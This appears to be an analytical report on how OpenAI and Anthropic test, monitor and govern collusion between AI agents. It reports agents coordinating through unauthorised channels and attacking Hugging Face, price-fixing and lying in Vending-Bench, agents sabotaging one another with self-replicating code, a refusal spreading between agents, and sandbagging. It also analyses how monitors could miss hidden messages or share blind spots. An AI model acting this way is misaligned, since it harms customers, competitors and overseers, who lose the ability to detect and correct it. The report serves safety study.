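In the October work on containment, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. It groups what the models found under three headings: escaping virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and "Communicating across isolated tasks". OpenAI is therefore testing for unapproved channels between agents as one kind of containment failure. Closing such a channel prevents coordination among agents that should be working alone, but an approved team of subagents could still pass a bad goal along a legitimate channel.

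OpenAI's training plans come closer to addressing that problem. It said in August that it was building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and that it would expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents. An agent with this training might have ignored the go-ahead with the six-minute deadline. The training may help less when agents share discoveries freely without anyone giving orders. Anderson also warns that a model that learns to resist other agents may hold more tightly to its current goal and become harder for people to correct.

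The most significant change to how OpenAI makes decisions is a planned set of escalation rules. In its August technical report, OpenAI listed "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" among the behaviours that may indicate misalignment. It said the rules, which it was still developing, would set a response for each level of severity. For the most severe alerts, it already expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under rules like these, the on-call staff in June would have had much less discretion to let the run continue.

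OpenAI has named the behaviour and promised a consequence, which is nearly enough to call the risk tracked. But the rules belong to its incident response plan, so they govern whether a particular run continues and do not settle whether OpenAI may release the model afterwards. The company could stop a run, repair the environment, restart, and later release a model with the same tendency to coordinate.

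### Rewriting the framework

A rule about release would belong in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting. According to Constantin, the company said that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI made the decision because of the Hugging Face attack and a finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it planned to deploy.

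On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. The Critical designation concerns the model's ability to attack computer systems, so it would apply equally to a model that never cooperated with its copies.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct. Outsiders may learn of unauthorised coordination through these disclosures, but a disclosure does not oblige OpenAI to do anything further.

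The second route could affect training directly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says that OpenAI is working on a framework for this. OpenAI already has a relevant measurement, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, but it did not discover that the rate was rising until it looked back after the attack. It could calculate this rate during each run and set in advance the level at which training stops.

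## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Risk Reports

Anthropic has published written arguments about the danger of sabotage by its models since October 2025, and it treats collusion between models as one way such an argument could fail. Version 3.4 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, does not mention collusion or interaction between agents, and it uses the word "agent" only in a passage on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic addresses the subject through a threshold for misaligned AI systems and the Risk Reports in which it assesses them.

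### How the policy came to cover sabotage

| Version | Provision closest to sabotage by AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model can replicate and adapt on its own | Higher safety standards apply automatically |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same ability, now only a "checkpoint" | Anthropic tests further and prepares safeguards faster |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Anthropic needs stronger security and a written case about misaligned goals |
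| 3.0, February 2026 | "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" | Anthropic assesses the risk in its Risk Reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" | The same |

Early versions of the policy focused on what a model could do. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded the replication threshold because it no longer thought this level of ability called for stronger safeguards, and it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By version 2.2, if a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic noted in the changelog that the danger at this threshold was generally sabotage from inside the company, not theft of the model.

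In version 3.0, Anthropic changed the threshold to cover AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how a company uses its models, so Anthropic could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more work. The plural "AI systems" could also cover several agents that could carry out sabotage only together. Version 3.4 keeps the same definition under a new name.

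The commitment attached to the threshold is weaker than the one in version 2.2. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It plans to describe its own models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. For the industry, it recommends a more demanding standard, a "strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world might end up less safe.

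Anthropic comes closest to discussing collusion when it describes a higher threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It warns that by then AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Yet as one safeguard at that level, it plans to have AI analyse logs of all critical development work for concerning behaviour by staff and other AI systems. Version 3.4 does not require the analysing model to differ from the models it monitors.

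### Where collusion enters the argument

Anthropic wrote a trial version of such an argument before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use in summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), gave almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible". It mainly concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic judged that some of its models already met the sabotage threshold and that its argument for safety was strong enough.

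The argument rests on four claims. Anthropic's experience and its training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. Tests found no such goals. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. And it was too limited, in reasoning without visible text and in carrying out long plans, to do much harm before someone caught it.

Collusion between models could undermine the claim about hiding. Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade, score and monitor Opus 4.6 during training and testing. If those models systematically covered for Opus 4.6, clean test results would mean very little. In a section headed "Limited opportunity for collusion", Anthropic calls this unlikely and offers three kinds of evidence.

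Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings, such as monitoring reinforcement learning. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the scoring models had missed, and no sign that a model had deliberately tampered with a score.

This is the best of the three, because a colluding scorer can't keep a transcript out of a random sample. But Anthropic barely checked some of its other methods in this way. One was SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on another. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Researchers read only a handful of those transcripts, so the figure depends heavily on model grading.

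**Tempting a monitor.** Anthropic also ran several small experiments in which Claude monitored another copy of itself and might have been tempted to overlook the copy's bad behaviour. It observed nothing concerning. This is the most direct test of collusion of the three, but small samples are weak evidence that something is rare. If a monitor covers up with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cover-up in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 trials, a monitor that covers up 9.5% of the time would still look perfect about once in 20 attempts:

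(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The number 30 is only an illustration, since Anthropic says only that its samples were small. Anthropic also relied largely on Claude Opus 4.5 to grade these experiments, so a failure shared by Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could affect both the monitor and the model grading it.

**Self-preference.** Anthropic told models that a piece of work was their own and asked them to grade it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured its own work on ambiguous questions of quality, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference. Anthropic rightly calls this less direct evidence, since a model can grade its own essays fairly and still decline to report a copy that sabotages an experiment. In real use, nobody tells a model that it is grading its own work, and it might behave differently if it recognised its own style instead.

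Anthropic had some evidence that Claude could expose misconduct in other models. In one exercise, an automated auditor found the hidden quirk in 7 of 10 versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that had been instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed quietly underperformed on research, a behaviour Anthropic worries about. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs among five models without flagging either of the other two. These results make blanket loyalty between Claude models look unlikely. However, the audited models were older or had been trained to misbehave in particular ways, and Anthropic had not repeated all the exercises with its most capable models.

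### Would a plan spread unnoticed?

Agents can also collude with other agents doing the same kind of work, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In February, Anthropic argued that such large-scale coordination would probably be discovered.

Anthropic reasoned that one copy of Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single session. A copy that became misaligned would have to pass on either the unusual text that had changed its behaviour or a complex plan with signals for coordinating the steps. It could do this by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post material online. All these channels carry plain text, which staff or automated monitors can read. If the material reached hundreds of copies over several days, somebody would probably come across it. Staff would have time to intervene, since most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to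 become irreversible. The first attempt to pass something on might also fail, or produce erratic behaviour that revealed the problem.

The copies might avoid detection by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography). Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 probably could not send complex plans this way, even to subagents in the same session. It had found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning, so the exact wording did not seem to carry hidden information. But this test covered one model reasoning for itself, not messages between copies. Anthropic expected the model's output to be generally free of hidden content but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence for this.

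The argument is fairly convincing for a long and unusual plan. It is weaker for a short idea such as "the other agents are doing this", which takes few words and looks harmless in a log. Copies also don't need to send each other anything if training has given them all the same tendency. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its argument from safeguards does not directly address simple misaligned actions spread across many sessions, and that it relies on its other claims for those.

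Anthropic may be right that somebody would see a spreading plan, but that person would also have to recognise it and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI staff, for example, saw agents exchanging messages weeks before the July attack but let a test run continue. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on those tests.

Anthropic also listed limits of its own:

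- Somebody who deliberately poisoned the training data could include detailed instructions for coordination, so the model would not have to work out a plan itself.
- Anthropic had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably staff reported bad behaviour.
- Automated monitors did not cover every internal use of its models, and did not cover customers' use at all.
- Anthropic had tested parts of its automated monitoring, but not the whole process from beginning to end.

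The second and fourth limits matter most for the argument about spreading plans, which assumes that a person or system will raise the alarm. The main automated monitor for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sampled at least 10% of most users' prompts.

### The eight pathways

Anthropic then describes eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. It rates how much protection comes from the model's apparent lack of motive and from Anthropic's own monitoring.

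| Pathway | Misaligned actions needed | Protection from lack of motive | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code that help future misaligned models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
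| Copying a model to an outside server and operating there | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running a lasting unauthorised copy inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Several of the eight involve one AI system helping or influencing another, though none is simply "collusion". A model could leave a weakness in Anthropic's code for a later model to find, without the two exchanging a message. It could also give its successor a misaligned goal by corrupting the successor's training data. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that corrupted data would have to get past future audits, which it expects to be better than today's.

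Widespread underperformance is the pathway where the number of copies matters most. Thousands of lazy bug fixes could seriously slow safety research, though one would matter little. The copies could do this without a shared plan, and each would write down little that a monitor could catch. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak here and relies mainly on its finding that the model lacks the motive to underperform. If scoring models had colluded to hide such a motive, this protection would fail too. Because people still took part in all critical research, Anthropic thought underperformance would at most roughly quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

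### What could change Anthropic's mind

Anthropic wrote that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it more closely. It also listed 13 claims on which the February argument depends and gave an example of something that would cast doubt on each. One example is a new model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena. Another is a deployment on one of the eight pathways in which fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing.

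None of the 13 claims is about collusion or coordination between copies. A discovery that Claude monitors protected other Claude models would presumably still count, since it would cast doubt on Anthropic's methods for detecting dangerous goals. But Anthropic gave no rate of cover-ups, even as an example, that would make it reconsider. Anthropic therefore includes collusion in its argument about overall risk but does not track it as a separate risk. The policy does usefully require Anthropic to either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or report significant changes, so it could not stop the monitoring its argument relies on without reporting it.

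### August 2026: two episodes and a higher rating

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed more capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model it called Model 2. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The August report describes two episodes in which Anthropic's own agents affected one another. In one, agents sharing a directory stopped one another, and in the other, a refusal spread among agents through a shared notebook. Ordinary shared files were enough to connect the agents in both cases, much as an internal service was enough to connect OpenAI's agents.

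The notebook is relevant to Anthropic's February argument that its safeguards would often prevent misaligned behaviour from spreading widely between copies unnoticed. The episode shows that a change in behaviour can pass between agents through a plain-text channel, without complex instructions or hidden messages, although a refusal is not a plan for sabotage and may sometimes be right. Anthropic did find out about it, which is some evidence in the company's favour. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly Anthropic would have noticed something less conspicuous than agents declining to work.

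Neither episode seems to have caused the higher rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's claims together would still imply a very low risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Interaction between agents may have contributed indirectly, if Anthropic was thinking partly of the attack on Hugging Face. The two episodes are observations with no set consequence, and in that sense Anthropic measured the behaviour but did not track it.

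thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct in time. During the company's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which the events at OpenAI had prompted. This does not involve agents colluding, but it is a clear case in which plain records existed and nobody read them soon enough.

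Anthropic also had Claude review the August risk assessment and published the review. Claude raised at least one real concern, that Anthropic's training may have made its tests less reliable. The review is a useful extra check, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism. But it is weak independent evidence, because a model trying to hide a problem in related models would have good reason to criticise a different part of the report.

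### The objection from correlated failures

Anderson objects that developers underestimate correlated failures, and recommends monitors from a different model family in an essay on the July attack. The objection matters for Anthropic's argument about spreading plans, which relies heavily on having many chances to catch the same thing, because those chances add less protection if they tend to fail together.

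Suppose that a harmful message reaches 300 sessions. A monitor samples 10% of them and recognises the message in 20% of the sessions it samples, so each session has a 2% chance of exposing the plan. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one session does so is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998, or 99.8%.

Now suppose the monitor always detects 20% of the kinds of message and never detects the rest. It still catches 2% of harmful sessions on average. But when a plan spreads, the monitor checks about 30 versions of the same message and either flags them all or misses them all, so the chance of detection drops from 99.8% to about 20%. Sampling more sessions would hardly help, but adding a second monitor that misses different kinds of message would.

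There are reasons to expect correlation between Anthropic's models and the models that monitor them. In February, Anthropic used Opus 4.5, a different model from the same family, to monitor Opus 4.6. It had trained Opus 4.6 partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which could easily pass on habits and blind spots. Anthropic also cites the model's continuity with its predecessors as evidence of safety. Greater similarity between the models strengthens this evidence but makes a predecessor less independent as a monitor.

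The changes since the pilot report involve the same trade-off. The pilot covered several models, including Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic first deployed Opus 4, it used Sonnet 3.7, from a different line of Claude models, as a monitor. It reports that Opus 4.5 is a more effective monitor. A more capable monitor probably catches more misconduct overall, and Anthropic was likely right to upgrade. But Opus 4.5 is the immediate predecessor of the model it monitors, so the upgrade may have increased the correlation between their failures.

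Many of Anthropic's safeguards do not depend on Claude's judgement, which partly addresses the risk of correlated failures. People must review code before it enters shared systems. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to steal a model, and staff who manage scarce computing hardware may notice unauthorised use. These safeguards fail for different reasons than a Claude monitor does, so they reduce the correlation considerably. They are less useful against widespread underperformance, which can occur without breaking any rule or moving any data.

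The problem returns in the way Anthropic set out its August argument. As thezvi summarises it, Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and, for each kind, multiplies three quantities:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the last quantity has to be estimated on the assumption that the misalignment exists and earlier tests missed it. Suppose that monitoring normally fails to prevent 5% of the harm. If the tests missed the problem because Claude graders have a blind spot, Claude monitors may well have the same one, and they might fail to prevent 50%. The risk would then be ten times as high as the estimate. thezvi similarly argues that misalignment that appears across many situations would, if it exists, already have escaped detection, so there is less reason to think that Anthropic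 has contained it. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models were better at acting covertly than it believes. The parts of its argument are therefore correlated, which probably helps explain why it assigned a higher rating than its individual claims would support.

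### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed several of these reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

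If the models can't carry out a complex sabotage campaign, it matters less whether their monitors would report one or collude with them. The monitors become more important as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also found that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report would therefore tend to overestimate the chance that someone would notice a plan spreading between agents.

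The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They question whether Anthropic has shown that the risk is low, but their doubts are not evidence that its models collude.

The limits on capability may not last long. In February, none of 16 Anthropic staff thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. By August, according to thezvi, Model 2 had scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also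 finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic wants the public and its own staff to take outside reviewers' judgements seriously. But version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an external review in only two cases: when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, which may be private. The policy does not require Anthropic to change a rating, improve a monitor or delay a model when a reviewer finds its argument inadequate.

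## Anthropic's system cards and its separate multi-agent research

Anthropic's system cards contain many more results about interacting agents than its policy and Risk Reports do. Most of these results concern how much a team of Claude models can achieve, and few concern how the agents treat one another. Anthropic ran its most thorough tests of how agents treat one another for a separate research study in August 2026. The results have had little visible effect on Anthropic's risk ratings, although some misconduct in a business simulation led the company to change how it trains its models.

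### Two copies in conversation

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported connecting two copies of Opus 4 and letting them talk with almost no instructions. The copies nearly always discussed consciousness and their own existence, and many conversations drifted into mutual thanks and spiritual language. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this. It saw the same drift in some tests where the model had a task.

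The experiment was part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare and had no bearing on the safety level Anthropic chose for Opus 4, which depended on the risk of biological weapons. But it is relevant to safety because it suggests that two copies can reinforce a slight tendency in each other until it dominates the conversation. Testers who only paired the model with a person might never see this.

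### Teams that search and write programs

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) brought back a dedicated capabilities section. Anthropic had left this section out of its previous five cards and published the results in launch announcements instead. The new card included a test of delegation in which an orchestrator received difficult questions but could not search for answers itself. It could only start subagents, which had search tools, and combine what they found.

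Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% when it worked alone with search tools. It scored 87.0% when it directed subagents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, and 92.3% when it directed copies of itself. The choice of orchestrator made a larger difference than the choice of subagents. With Sonnet 4.5 subagents, Opus 4.5 scored 85.4% as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5%.

These gains were relevant to Anthropic's decision, in the same card, that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold for AI research because it could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 staff who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could. Anthropic added that models with highly effective scaffolding might not be very far from the threshold. Its summary of the decision did not mention the gain of 17.5 percentage points it had just measured from subagents, which are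 one form of scaffolding. That result would not have settled the matter, since finding facts on the web is a poor proxy for weeks of research, but it was a reason to test teams of agents on the research tasks themselves.

Anthropic tested its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, on BrowseComp, a public set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Its *System Card* (February 2026) reports scores of 86.57% for an orchestrator with subagents and 83.73% for the best single-agent set-up, a difference of about 36 questions.

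Both figures include corrections Anthropic made after running a better detector in March for unintended solutions, such as coming across a leaked answer. The detector found 3 more cases among the single agent's answers and 11 among the team's. Anthropic marked the 3 as wrong but reran the 11 with the leaks blocked, and the team still got 8 right. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the team's lead would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. A team may be more likely to come across leaked answers because it searches more, but these counts are weak evidence of that because they cover only what the first detector missed.

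Later cards show gains of a similar size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 each have a section on multi-agent work. A forum summary of the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, which was released between them, gives 88.0% for one agent and 93.3% for several. Natural 20's newsletter item *mythos 5 just got released* attributes the higher figure to subagents running in parallel.

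| Model | Date of card | BrowseComp, one agent | BrowseComp, best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.5% | 93.6% |

Part of each gain may come from using more tokens, not from working together. The best Opus 4.8 team's orchestrator had no token limit, while the single agent was limited to 10 million. A more even comparison is a team of five equal agents that could message one another and had 5 million tokens between them. It scored 85.4%, barely above the single agent, in a fifth of the time.

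Speed is the clearer benefit. Five copies of Opus 5 worked 5.6 times as fast as one, and ten copies 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little extra time. When Anthropic also had teams rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation, five copies reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one copy needed.

Anthropic does not appear to have used any of these team scores in a policy judgement. The Opus 5 card says that Anthropic's risk assessment begins with capability tests of "individual models". The phrase distinguishes one model from the company's whole range, not one agent from a team, so it does not rule out testing teams against the thresholds. But Anthropic reports the team scores in a separate chapter on capabilities, and warns that they are only a guide to relative performance because it collected them on a pre-release configuration without the usual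 safety classifiers.

### What a team score leaves out

In the multi-agent sections of its system cards for Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) and Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic compares accuracy, speed, token use and, for Opus 5, cost. It does not report how often an agent misled a teammate, dropped a safety instruction or accepted a bad order. Its transcripts of these runs might already contain this information, since the agents in most of the set-ups exchanged messages through a dedicated tool.

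A system in which a lead agent starts subagents that see only its instructions, not the original task, would suit a safety test particularly well. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 exploited much the same lack of context. As Anderson recounts, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that the group had used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic could give the lead agent a harmful task and measure how often it refuses to divide the task, and how often a subagent recognises what its part is for.

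A good teamwork score also doesn't show whether agents will cooperate when they are supposed to work alone. On 4 August 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute announced that copies of the model had cooperated in this way during cybersecurity tests. According to Anderson, they coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less egregious than the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

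### Cartels in a vending machine business

The most prominent evidence of misconduct between agents in Anthropic's cards comes from a business simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, built by the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines and can write to one another.

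On the test Anthropic calls Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 made more money than any earlier model, but Andon Labs noticed that it also behaved badly more often. Anthropic reports that it colluded on prices, deceived other players and took advantage of one who was desperate. It asked one player to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, saying that it and another player had agreed to those prices. It also lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. The cases with rival players presumably come from the Arena version of the test, since Anthropic's description of the basic game mentions no rivals. Anthropic gives examples rather than rates, so a later model could look better or worse simply because someone read more transcripts.

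Anthropic suspected that the instructions had contributed to the misconduct, since they told the model that only its bank balance would count and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic wasn't sure how much this mattered, but warned developers to be more careful with such wording than they had been with earlier models. It still released Opus 4.6, saying that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it had observed were large enough to change its deployment assessment.

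Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. It removed that training for Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct in the new model. Anthropic did not extend this explanation to the price-fixing by Opus 4.6, so the cause of that remains less certain.

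| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | $4,967 | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

At maximum effort, the highest setting for how much a model reasons and works on a task, Opus 4.8 ended with 73% less money than Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals with other agents. A model needs some negotiating skill to organise a cartel, so Opus 4.8 may have behaved better partly because it was a weaker negotiator. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

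The scoring adds to the problem, because a model can raise its balance by fixing prices or withholding refunds. Judged only by its balances, Opus 4.8 would look like a step backwards. Anthropic also used the test for Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Like Opus 4.8, Fable 5 did better at high effort than at maximum effort, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

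Anthropic dropped part of its training because of the Vending-Bench results, though its policy did not require this. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as very low, based on evidence that included monitoring during training, tests of the model's ability to act covertly and its wider alignment assessment. The Andon Labs findings are part of that assessment and may have counted indirectly, but Anthropic did not discuss them, or any other test of a group of agents, when explaining the rating.

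### The study of August 2026

On 13 August, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which investigates dangerous capabilities, published a much broader set of experiments, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It covers both what groups of Claude agents can do and how they behave. It does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or any system card.

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

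The group could search anywhere, however, and about half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the number of tokens they used. The methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so a developer who tested either one alone would miss much of what the model could find. Anderson thinks real attackers would gain more from coordination than this comparison suggests. They can act in parallel before defenders respond, and one agent can tell another which kind of flaw to look for.

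**Building a game together.** In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, but the models failed to cooperate in different ways. In the largest groups, agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so their high completion rates didn't show that they could cooperate. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with much shared work.

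The study also supports the concern that copies of a model make the same choices. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 gave their code branches the same name. This was harmless, but similar uniformity caused a breakdown when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. They all repeatedly asked the system to take their jobs, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

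### Price-fixing without a conversation

Anthropic also tested collusion directly in a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item, charge 16 and share 300 customers equally. Each earns 6 × 100 = 600. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 wins all the customers and earns 5.99 × 300 = 1,797. Each seller has a strong reason to undercut the others, and competition should push the price down towards 10. If the game lasts for many rounds, the sellers can keep the price high as long as each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

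In Anthropic's version, between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first clearly is, since the agents made an explicit agreement, but the second is less certain because sellers in full competition would also charge the same price. A price well above the wholesale cost would suggest collusion, but Anthropic published neither the margins nor the number of runs. If the margins were high, the second result would be more worrying than the first, because a monitor that read the agents' messages would not detect it.

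As in Vending-Bench, the agents' goal was profit. Running the same game with an instruction to obey competition law would show whether the models collude because they treat profit as all that matters, or whether they collude even when told not to.

### When agents should believe one another

Two further experiments test trust. In one, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

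The other experiment poses the opposite problem, in which the group has to listen to a single member. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favour the wrong candidate, but each agent also has facts of its own, which together show that the other candidate is better. The group succeeds only if its members share their own facts and give enough weight to each other's.

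Anthropic ran this 400 times for each model. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 gave that option a majority in about 85% of runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. If four agents each tossed a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time (5 of 16 cases), so the other models' groups ranged from well below chance to slightly above it.

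Tests of a single agent would not reveal this failure, which also matters for oversight. Suppose four AI reviewers examine some code and only one sees the line that shows sabotage. If they behave like most of the groups in this experiment, that reviewer may never mention the line, or the other three may persuade it to drop the matter. Anthropic points out that developers can't fix both problems by making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical, because either change would make one problem worse. It thinks agents need something like the reputations and courts that help people decide whom to believe.

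### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Its August Risk Report describes a similar episode, in which agents sharing a directory stopped one another. In the experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They worked on a shared machine, and none knew at first about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour runs for each model.

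All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Some used self-replicating malicious code. Anthropic then sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to a settlement.
- Not settled: the conflict continued until time ran out.

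With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is a large improvement, but the measure covers only how a run ended. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. If the program had been serving customers, much of the damage would have happened before the truce.

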